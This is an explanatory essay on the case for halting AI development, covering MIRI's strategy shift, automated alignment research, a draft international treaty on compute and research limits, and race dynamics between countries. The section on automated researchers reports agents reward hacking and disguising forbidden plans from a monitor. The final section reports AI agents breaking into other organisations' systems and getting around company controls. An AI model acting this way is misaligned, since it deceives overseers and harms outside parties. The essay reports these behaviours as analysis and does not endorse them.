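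MIRI didn't know whether people who had paid for alignment research would also pay for a public campaign. Its December 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million of its $6 million goal. Then Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its reserves roughly tripled as a result.

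### Buying time or saving time

Soares's argument about the deadline compares the pace of safety research with the pace of AI development. If dangerous AI will arrive before researchers, at their present pace, learn how to build superintelligence safely, people can either speed up the research or delay AI.

MIRI thinks solving alignment will take much longer than building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people in every domain. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. Nobody has a comparable forecast for solving alignment. The essay *We're not ready*, which also favours a pause, says that nobody can put a timeline on the necessary breakthroughs and that even decades might not be enough.

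An example with invented numbers shows when an extra person does more good in policy. Let S be 30 years and A be 10, and suppose 1,000 equally productive people work on alignment. An extra person-year of work then moves the field forward by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. A year of policy work is better if it delays dangerous AI by more than nine hours on average. If the only possible delay is a 20-year halt, a year of policy work does as much good as a year of alignment work when it raises the probability of that halt by 1 in 20,000. At that rate, 200 advocates working for five years would raise the probability by five percentage points. Someone who considers a halt very unlikely could still believe that advocates can have this much effect.

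The answer depends heavily on how many people are already doing useful research:

| People doing useful alignment research | Time one extra person-year takes off S | Rise in the chance of a 20-year halt that would match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 hours | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 1 in 2,000 |
| 20 | 18 days | 1 in 400 |

This treats every hour as equally valuable, which is wrong if there is a deadline. Saving nine hours makes a difference only if researchers would otherwise have missed the deadline by less than nine hours. A pessimist might give a 1 per cent chance that research will finish less than a year too late, and a 50 per cent chance that it will finish less than 20 years too late. If there are 1,000 researchers, an extra year of work by one of them raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 in 100,000 on these estimates. An advocate can match that by making a 20-year halt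 more likely by 1 in 50,000. For an optimist who puts the two chances at 5 and 60 per cent, the advocate has to make the halt more likely by 1 in 12,000. So the worse someone thinks the situation is, the less an advocate has to achieve to be worth more than a researcher, as long as a 20-year halt would still be long enough.

The example also assumes that research continues at full speed during the halt and that campaigning never backfires. If either assumption is wrong, advocates have to achieve more. But ten times as many researchers probably wouldn't make progress ten times as fast, which favours policy.

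### Did MIRI give up on research too easily?

Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote to MIRI's update. She supported a short-term push for regulation, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run and that MIRI should hire more empirical researchers. They could work on questions regulators need answered, such as how to write safety standards with measurable requirements. She thought the debate lacked technical evidence for government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, and needed it more than philosophical arguments for the public. She also didn't expect much from regulation within one to three years.

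Her proposal would use research to lengthen A, so it doesn't fall neatly under either research or policy. MIRI has done some of this. Its governance team helped with the European Union's code of practice for AI, and Scher was invited to speak about verification to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. MIRI's June update, *Announcing* (2026), lists six new papers by the team. But much of this work concerns treaties and chips, and Thiergart also wanted experiments that would persuade other scientists.

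A reader of the update made a different objection, that slow progress so far is weak evidence that alignment is hard. By this reader's count, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and many of them thought alike. Nineteenth-century physicists similarly spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, because they shared a mistaken idea of space and time. Progress came quickly once Einstein dropped that idea.

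If this is right, the last row of the table applies, and an advocate has to achieve 50 times as much as in the first row. That is a strong reason for anyone with a new idea to stay in research, but a weaker reason to expect success in time, since the physicists needed those decades and MIRI doesn't think alignment researchers have that long.

Another reader, who had told MIRI in 2011 that it was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, thought it was now probably overconfident about how hard alignment is. This reader still put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50 per cent, and thought that more than enough to justify something like a pause. So a person can reject MIRI's near-certainty and still agree with much of its policy.

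Others worried that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage young researchers. One reply was that people should do what they think works, and shouldn't pretend to believe in a plan to keep others working on it. That is fair, but discouraging researchers would still slow alignment research. If MIRI's pessimism drove away 20 of the 1,000 researchers in the example, its advocates would need to make up for about a week of lost progress every year.

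### Time for what?

If people can't solve alignment at all, lengthening A only postpones the disaster. This problem is more serious for MIRI than for most supporters of a halt, because its leaders doubt that people as they are now could solve alignment. According to MIRI's update, both Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability. They would rather use the time to make some people much more intelligent and let those people work on alignment.

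They mention uploading, which means copying a person's brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks as the person did. Biological methods are another possibility. Soares argues that the risks are far lower than with AI built from scratch. He also thinks regulators would find it easier to judge whether enhancement had worked than whether it was safe to resume AI development.

Readers disagreed about whether any of this could happen soon enough. One thought that gene editing for intelligence was infeasible because thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect, and that breeding smarter people by selecting embryos would take generations. Another replied that scientists already knew enough variants to raise the IQ of an edited embryo by about 30 points, though editing an adult would probably have a much smaller effect. Even if the second reader is right, a child born from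 such an embryo in 2030 would be 25 in 2055, so a halt would have to last at least a generation before these people could start work, and longer before they finished. Uploading wouldn't require waiting for children to grow up, but it needs far more detailed brain scans than anyone can make today.

Enhanced people could also be dangerous. A very fast uploaded mind might cause a catastrophe by accident, and whoever owned the computer would have total power over the person inside it. One proposed safeguard is to upload many different people and enhance them slowly, so that none gets far ahead of the others.

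Will, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued in reply to Malo Bourgon that people should start building a field of uploading research now if a halt is likely to be short or fragile, so that researchers are ready to use the time, but that this work can wait if the halt can last as long as necessary. A MIRI employee thought it made more sense for MIRI to encourage others to work on enhancement than to take it up directly. MIRI's plan therefore depends on research that MIRI is not doing itself and that may take longer than governments are willing to wait.

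Supporters of a halt don't have to accept this plan. Someone who thinks ordinary researchers could solve alignment in 30 years can support a halt simply to give them that time. Other uses of the time don't depend on alignment. The reader who put the chance of doom from failed alignment at 50 per cent also saw a 50 per cent chance of losing most of the future's value even if alignment succeeded.

### Can AI do the research?

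A third answer is that AI systems could do much of the alignment work themselves, which has become more plausible since 2024. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, followed in August with a broader test. In it, agents running on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train other models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour.

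| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
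| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked that the method didn't use test data or copy answers from a stronger model. If it passed, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and another program scored the result on three to five public tests. Most of the models had two to four billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.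 The researchers rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

On each of the ten failures, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The leading methods also improved scores on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

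For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The test favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so it was probably partly luck. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the humans $150.

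In a further test, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This test is closer to what developers would need in practice, since they want today's AI to help align a more capable successor.

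These results are some evidence against MIRI's pessimism about technical work, because they show that AI can quickly and cheaply reduce failures that people know how to measure. The main reply is that reducing such failures is not the hard part of alignment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, had made this argument three months earlier in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They think automated research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them.

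Like MIRI, they start from the fact that nobody can safely test whether a very capable system would seize power. Researchers have to test something easier and then judge what the result implies about the real danger. They also have to combine many such results, which may all share the same mistake. If ten tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 10 billion when the tests are independent, but 1 in 10 when they all have the same blind spot. Research done by copies of one AI model is especially likely to have shared blind spots. In most sciences, later experiments would reveal the error, but here people might discover it only after they had released the system.

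Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that people can't easily check, and that the worst failures may appear only when agents work for days at a time, so that each experiment takes far longer than half an hour. Reward hacking, one of their ten failures, also led to the Hugging Face break-in, which was on a far larger scale than anything in their tests. Their own agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in some they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor.

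The slowest necessary part of the research determines S. If nobody can measure that part, fixing ten measurable failures shortens S only by freeing people to work on it, though at $4 an hour it might free quite a few. Bowkis and colleagues want more research into training AI to do well on tasks where people are poor judges of the results. So someone can agree with MIRI that current results miss the hard part and still conclude that the field needs more alignment researchers, provided they work on that part.

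Automation affects A as well. In the earlier example, tripling the pace of alignment research would cut S from 30 years to 10, just in time. But if AI also triples the pace at which companies make AI more capable, A falls from 10 years to a little over three, and S is still three times as long. Delay becomes more valuable in this case, because the gap is under seven years instead of 20 and a much shorter halt would close it, as long as automated alignment research could continue in the meantime. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because developers get quicker feedback on capability. Joe Carlsmith makes the general point in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that even if AI does most or all of the alignment work, it matters how much time it has.

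### What is right for MIRI may not be right for everyone

MIRI was deciding how to use its own staff and money. Its main research programme had failed, by its own account, while its arguments were reaching a large audience. It also depends on donors rather than on selling AI, so it can call for a halt more easily than an AI company can. The change of strategy was therefore probably sensible even for someone who thinks alignment will take 15 years rather than several generations. Thiergart's disagreement was also mostly about what MIRI does best.

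None of this means a researcher with access to frontier models should leave to become a campaigner. In the example, everyone is equally good at both jobs, but differences between people are probably larger than many of the differences in the table. Each additional person also adds less as more people take up the same job. If everyone followed MIRI, the table's last row would soon describe the field, and the next person would do much more good in research.

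Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, supports a large effort to restrain AI development. But he disagrees with advocates who want the AI safety community to give up on technical progress and work almost exclusively on restraint. He thinks it is well worth trying to learn how to make AI safe, especially automated alignment researchers, even if alignment is difficult. Under MIRI's own plan, somebody would have to do this work eventually, because MIRI doesn't want a permanent halt.

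## What would a halt forbid, and how would it be checked?

A halt only gives researchers more time if governments can stop everyone else from building superintelligence in the meantime. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has fifteen articles, which borrow heavily from agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. AI becomes more capable mainly because companies train it with more computing power and researchers find better methods, so the draft limits both. Most of the text is about how governments would check each other's compliance. The numbers in the draft are the drafters' best guesses, which they expect negotiators to revise.

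### Limits on training

The draft sorts training runs by the total computation they use. Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. Developers would need permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. For models that already existed when the agreement took effect, the ban on further training would start at 10²³ FLOP.

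The limit of 10²⁴ operations is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many, so companies couldn't build new models as large as many they already sell. PauseAI's limit is ten times higher. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave a margin for unexpected abilities and for better methods, which will get more out of each operation.

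To get permission for a medium-sized run, a developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the data centre and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list. International staff could examine the model during training and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities. The staff could also make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

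The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

### What the limits mean in chips and days

The draft measures hardware in units of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. It assumes that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, a figure the drafters call realistic but optimistic.

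| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | None |

Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which is twice the number of chips that Yudkowsky and Soares would allow in their book. Because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, the rule would affect very few private individuals. Someone training on 16 unregistered chips could reach the level that requires permission in a week, but would need two years to reach the banned level.

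The deadlines come from an appendix and don't quite match the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need 12 days for a banned run, so registering it by day 10 is just soon enough. But a cluster of 9,000 chips has the same deadline and could finish one in about 31 hours. Scher and colleagues want governments to start monitoring all clusters above 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect, which would close most of this gap.

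### Finding the chips and watching what they do

Data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide because satellites can detect their buildings, power lines and waste heat. Intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether sites with 1,000 chips could be found, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For small clusters, governments would have to rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians, undercover operations and payments to owners who come forward.

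Each country would give an international technical body a register of its chip clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips in each, and update it every 90 days. Owners would need approval before moving chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their current owners. Owners of clusters with fewer than about 1,000 chips would have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

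New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Any factory where they couldn't do this would have to stop making AI chips.

Inspectors would then have to tell permitted uses of the chips from prohibited ones. The main permitted use is inference, which means running an existing model. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work and check that the results matched. They could also install cameras and measure power use, heat and network traffic. Another method is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the techniques of 2025, chips have to exchange data much faster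 to train a model than to run one, so slow cables would make training a large model impractical while still letting the chips run models for users. Chips would have to stay off wherever inspectors couldn't be sure how they were being used.

Monitoring chips remotely would be less intrusive, but the drafters expect secure enough technology to take another two to five years to develop.

People could therefore keep using the versions of ChatGPT and similar services that existed when the agreement began. Companies could still make modest changes to them, within the 10²³ FLOP limit.

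### Who would be in charge

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could add more. The council would act only if all members agreed, and any member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

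Scher and colleagues intended the consensus requirement to make the limits hard to weaken, but it makes them just as hard to tighten. If training methods keep improving, the limits must be lowered to stay equally strict, and either government could block that by withholding approval.

Inspections of suspected secret sites have the same weakness. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only after the council had approved the inspection by consensus. As long as the council consists of the United States and China, each could veto an inspection on its own territory. The two countries would therefore depend largely on their own intelligence services to catch each other cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention would be a better model. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that it gives the inspected country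 no right to refuse, although no country has ever demanded such an inspection.

A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A member could take these actions against members or non-members if it had credible evidence that they were trying to build superintelligence. The attacking member would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself.

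Scher and colleagues include the threat of force because they think it is essential for deterrence, and they want to spell out its limits so that countries are less likely to abuse it. They cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but first it would have to disable or hand over its registered clusters and chip-making equipment. The drafters admit that such barriers are hard to enforce. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

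### What if the algorithms keep improving?

A reader who replied to MIRI's 2024 communications strategy raised the most serious technical objection to a cap on computing power. The reader argued that algorithms improve at least as fast as companies add computing power, and that researchers find most of these improvements in small test runs. If so, a cap on large runs would hardly slow algorithmic progress.

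How much a cap on training compute would achieve depends on the growth of effective compute, the calculation in a training run multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Scher and colleagues rely on estimates from the research institute Epoch AI that the compute in frontier training runs grows four to five times a year, while the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and it would still grow threefold a year if compute were capped.

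Because growth compounds, reaching the same point would take about 2.5 times as long with the cap as without it (log 15 divided by log 3), not five times as long. If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead of the estimated threefold, it would take only about 1.9 times as long.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth of effective compute without a cap | Growth with a cap | Time to a hundredfold gain without a cap | Time with a cap | Slowdown |
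|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 times a year | 3 times a year | 1.7 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 times |
| 6 times | 30 times a year | 6 times a year | 1.4 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 times |

This assumes that the cap doesn't affect algorithmic progress, but a cap could speed that progress up or slow it down. Companies that can't improve their models by adding chips may assign more people to work on algorithms. On the other hand, Scher reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at scale. A cap would make these improvements harder to find. But he also reports that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Under the draft, anyone could own that many chips without registering them.

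The draft's cap is also below the present frontier, so it would set new training back before progress resumed. If efficiency tripled every year, though, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after about four years produce a model as capable as 10²⁶ FLOP does today. The rule on unregistered chips would weaken even sooner, because after two and a half years one chip could do the work of 16 today. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

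Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. And someone might find an entirely different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips.

### Limits on research

The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The research restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips and how to make them. Officials would classify each kind of work as controlled (legal under supervision) or prohibited. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general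 abilities.

Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the total effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and investors would leave. If effort fell to 10 per cent and progress fell in proportion, efficiency would take ten years to triple instead of one, and a hundredfold gain would take about 42 years instead of four. Scher calls his estimate speculative, and progress would probably fall by less than effort, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas. Even so, a research ban half as effective as this would gain far more time than a cap on compute alone.

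Whether it could work depends on whether governments can check it. Scher lists 28 possible methods, in four groups:

| What inspectors want to know or prevent | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Rewards for whistleblowers, spying, search warrants, undercover operations | Research needs few chips and leaves few physical traces |
| Forbidden work at known AI organisations | AI that checks all their code, resident auditors, review of research plans | Organisations may hide code or trick the AI that checks it |
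| Forbidden work on registered chips | Review of training code for new methods, automatic screening of what users ask models to do | Unregistered chips escape it |
| The spread of AI that can do AI research | Limits on training such models, better security at companies | Companies probably can't keep out a determined state |

He thinks the best ways to find secret projects are whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, both of which already exist. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives people who report financial crimes between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known organisations he prefers automatic checks, which could flag violations without showing inspectors everything else a company does. But much of the technology for checking what chips are doing still needs years of development.

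One of his more promising methods is to review the code of every training run on registered chips and look for techniques that nobody had published before the ban. A secret group might find a better algorithm using a handful of chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors know about the large clusters.

The number of people to watch is also manageable, since Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands have the skills to advance the frontier. But that helps only while people do the research. He expects that by the time an agreement takes effect, AI systems will be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it. Someone could then run copies of those systems on hidden chips, and unlike human researchers, the copies couldn't change jobs, tell a journalist or ask for asylum.

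### Secret sites

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China, so the hardware for such data centres may already exist.

The danger from such a site would depend on its size. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days but would need more than three years for one of 10²⁶. With 100,000 chips, the larger run would take 12 days, but the chips alone would draw 70 megawatts, and inspectors would look for that kind of power use even in places such as aluminium smelters. So a secret project small enough to hide couldn't quickly overtake today's best models unless it found much better algorithms. The research ban therefore matters here too, although inspectors would find it hardest to enforce at a small hidden site.

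Researchers might also move to a country outside the agreement. MIRI answers that such a country would have few chips, because members would refuse to sell them, and that its existing ones would wear out. Members would make it illegal for their citizens to help with prohibited research anywhere, and would pay former AI developers to do safer work. MIRI concedes that a country with little computing power might eventually cancel out the members' advantage through better algorithms, but expects this to take many years. That seems reasonable for a poor country working alone, but it is less reassuring if the country has a stolen copy of a model that can do the research itself.

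### Models that anyone can download

Companies have released the parameters of many models to the public, and no treaty can recall them. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the parameters of many of these were public. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using them. They would try to prevent only large modifications, which is why they include the separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training.

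That limit would be hard to enforce on a small scale, since 16 unregistered chips could reach it in 73 days. People can also get better results from an old model without further training by instructing it better. The drafters' main answer in 2025 was that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. If that is no longer true when governments sign an agreement, inspectors will have to monitor how models are used as well as how companies train them, which is much more intrusive and may not be possible. Scher suggests allowing chips to run only approved models, but notes that similar locks on music and films have a poor record.

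### Civil liberties and scientific freedom

Many of these measures would give governments more power over their citizens. Scher's list includes lie detectors, monitoring software on researchers' computers, and workplaces that ban phones. He warns that governments could misuse such methods to suppress political opponents or legitimate research.

Scher and colleagues reply that continuing as now threatens freedom more, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That assumes somebody could control one, which MIRI doubts, so their argument for accepting the surveillance has to rest mostly on the risk of extinction. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and keep some research secret, and they propose narrow powers, public reporting and oversight by several countries. These safeguards would probably help in countries with independent courts,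 but it is less clear how they would help a researcher in China.

The drafters agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope the ban will have a negligible effect outside AI, but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within the field. American law has a partial precedent in the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, thinks of it. Nobody knows whether that is constitutional. The government went to court in 1979 to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing and teaching AI methods would affect far more people and would almost certainly be challenged in court.

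Supporters of a halt want alignment research to continue, but safety research is often hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. The technique for training chatbots that Christiano helped invent came out of work on alignment, and it also made language models useful enough to sell. Under the draft, officials would have to decide whether such work was controlled or prohibited. If they were too strict, safety researchers could legally do little with the time a halt gave them. If they were too lenient, developers could continue prohibited work by calling it safety research.

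### How would the halt end?

The agreement would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for ending it open, but suggest four: 

- alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set out to solve
- experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence
- governments can prevent misuse and keep dangerous models from spreading
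- a single, internationally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution

Governments could add others, such as a plan for mass unemployment. The drafters think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last for decades, in case alignment is as hard as they fear.

The second condition will be the hardest to judge. Researchers can show that a method works on the models they have, but the halt would prevent them from building the more capable ones it has to work on. The council would have to decide by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other wanted to end it, though a government that lost patience could still withdraw. Scher and colleagues also foresee that leaders may have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds despite the agreement and the risk of abandoning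 the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

They believe their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when they wrote it, in late 2025. It relies on AI development continuing to need large numbers of specialised chips, and they already saw signs that this might change, as companies found ways to improve a model's answers by giving it more computing time after training. Every year of delay also means more chips to find, better algorithms in circulation and more capable models that nobody can recall. They also acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to sign such an agreement.

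## Would rival countries agree to stop?

A common objection to a halt is that only the more cautious countries would stop. The governments most worried about AI are the most likely to sign an agreement and keep to it. Governments that worry less, or that break promises more easily, would refuse to sign or carry on in secret. One of the least cautious developers would then build the first superintelligence, perhaps some years later than otherwise, and nobody more careful would be close enough to compete.

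Countries would also have an unusually strong incentive to cheat. In *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (Greenberg, 2026), Malo Bourgon of MIRI said that whoever controlled a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. A country that hides a few extra missiles gains far less. MIRI doubts that anyone could control such a system, but a government that believed it could would still have a reason to cheat.

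### One company, one country or everyone

The objection is strongest against a company that stops alone, because its competitors would carry on and the world would gain a little time at most.

A country that stops alone gives up some of its lead. If the United States is two years ahead of China, it could stop for a year and still be ahead. But nobody knows exactly how large the lead is, and an open-ended stop would eventually use it up.

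A conditional stop, in which each country stops only if the others do, avoids most of this. If China refuses, the United States loses only the time spent negotiating. The remaining objection is that China would sign and cheat, or would use the stop to catch up in other ways.

One Astral Codex Ten reader thought China might well agree to a verified pause on training today because it is behind in chips and chip factories and could close that gap during the pause. Another replied that this was a reason to negotiate soon, since China would have less to gain from a pause in two years. MIRI's draft treaty would partly address the first reader's point by restricting research on better chips as well as training.

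A third reader didn't believe that supporters would insist on the condition, because people who write that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence sound as if they would want their country to stop even if its rivals refused. Some probably would, though on MIRI's premises stopping alone would do little good.

### A two-country example

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or stop. Winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it is worth 0, and a mutual stop is worth 6 to each. Each country loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. The probability of a catastrophe is p whether one or both countries race. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning.

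A country that races while its rival stops has an expected payoff of 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. That is more than the 6 it would get from a mutual stop only if p is below 4/110, about 3.6 per cent. Anyone who thinks the risk is higher than that should prefer a mutual stop to racing unopposed.

If the rival races, however, a country that stops can expect −100p, because it loses the race and still suffers any catastrophe. If it races too, it can expect 5(1 − p) − 100p, which is better unless catastrophe is certain. So a country can be convinced that racing is very dangerous and still race.

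| Risk of catastrophe | Race alone | Both race | Stop while the rival races | How likely the rival must be to stop before stopping is the better choice | The same, if losing is worth −50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 3.95 | −1 | No probability is high enough | No probability is high enough |
| 5% | 4.5 | −0.25 | −5 | 76% | 95% |
| 20% | −12 | −16 | −20 | 18% | 57% |
| 50% | −45 | −47.5 | −50 | 5% | 23% |

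At a risk of 1 per cent, each country does better by racing, whether or not the other stops, although both would be better off if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Better inspections wouldn't help, because a country would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. Only a higher estimate of the risk, or a penalty for racing, would change its choice.

At 20 per cent, each country wants to do whatever the other does, so whether they stop depends on how much they trust each other. Surprisingly little trust is needed if losing is merely disappointing, but someone who thinks a rival's victory would mean living under a foreign dictatorship needs much more. The last column represents that case, which one of the blog's readers feared if China won.

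For both countries to stop, leaders in each have to put the risk above the 3.6 per cent threshold. If American leaders put it at 20 per cent and Chinese leaders put it at 1 per cent, China will race, and the United States, knowing this, will race as well. Persuading only one government is therefore not enough.

The example may make racing look better than it is, because two competitors would probably take more risks than one. If the risk is 20 per cent with one country racing and more than about 24 per cent with both, a country does better to stop even if its rival continues. But if losing is worth −50, stopping alone makes sense only if the second racer raises the risk above 50 per cent.

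The example also assumes that each country chooses only once. A real race takes years, and a country that catches its rival cheating can resume development, so trusting the rival is less risky if inspectors work quickly. But governments contain many decision-makers, and another reader of the blog expected a US military or intelligence agency to cheat in secret whatever elected leaders had promised. That reader also thought both sides might deliberately negotiate weak inspections to make cheating possible. Someone else replied that even a halt with secret cheating would slow AI down, since companies could no longer profit from the race or learn from millions of users. Such a halt might slow safety research more than AI development, because outside researchers would have only old models to study.

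### Companies that paused in 2026

AI companies have had the same race problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

In June, Anthropic proposed that leading laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together, if they could verify each other's compliance. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis from Shanghai, found little response from the industry. Google had released a new model the day before the proposal, and Anthropic released two of its own five days after it. Anthropic's releases were consistent with its proposal, since the condition for pausing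 hadn't been met, but the proposal won't slow development unless other laboratories accept it.

Companies did pause some work on their own later in the summer, after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that for two weeks in August it paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Bloomberg reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a test model on 21 August, while that run was still on hold. OpenAI began rolling out its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

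In late September, OpenAI went further after another agent got around its controls. The Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

So a frontier company can stop for a few weeks and survive. But these pauses were for repairs after accidents, and each company decided for itself when its repairs were good enough. The pauses are weak evidence about a mutual stop, because no competitor had promised to match them. They do support the claim that competitors won't wait without such a promise.

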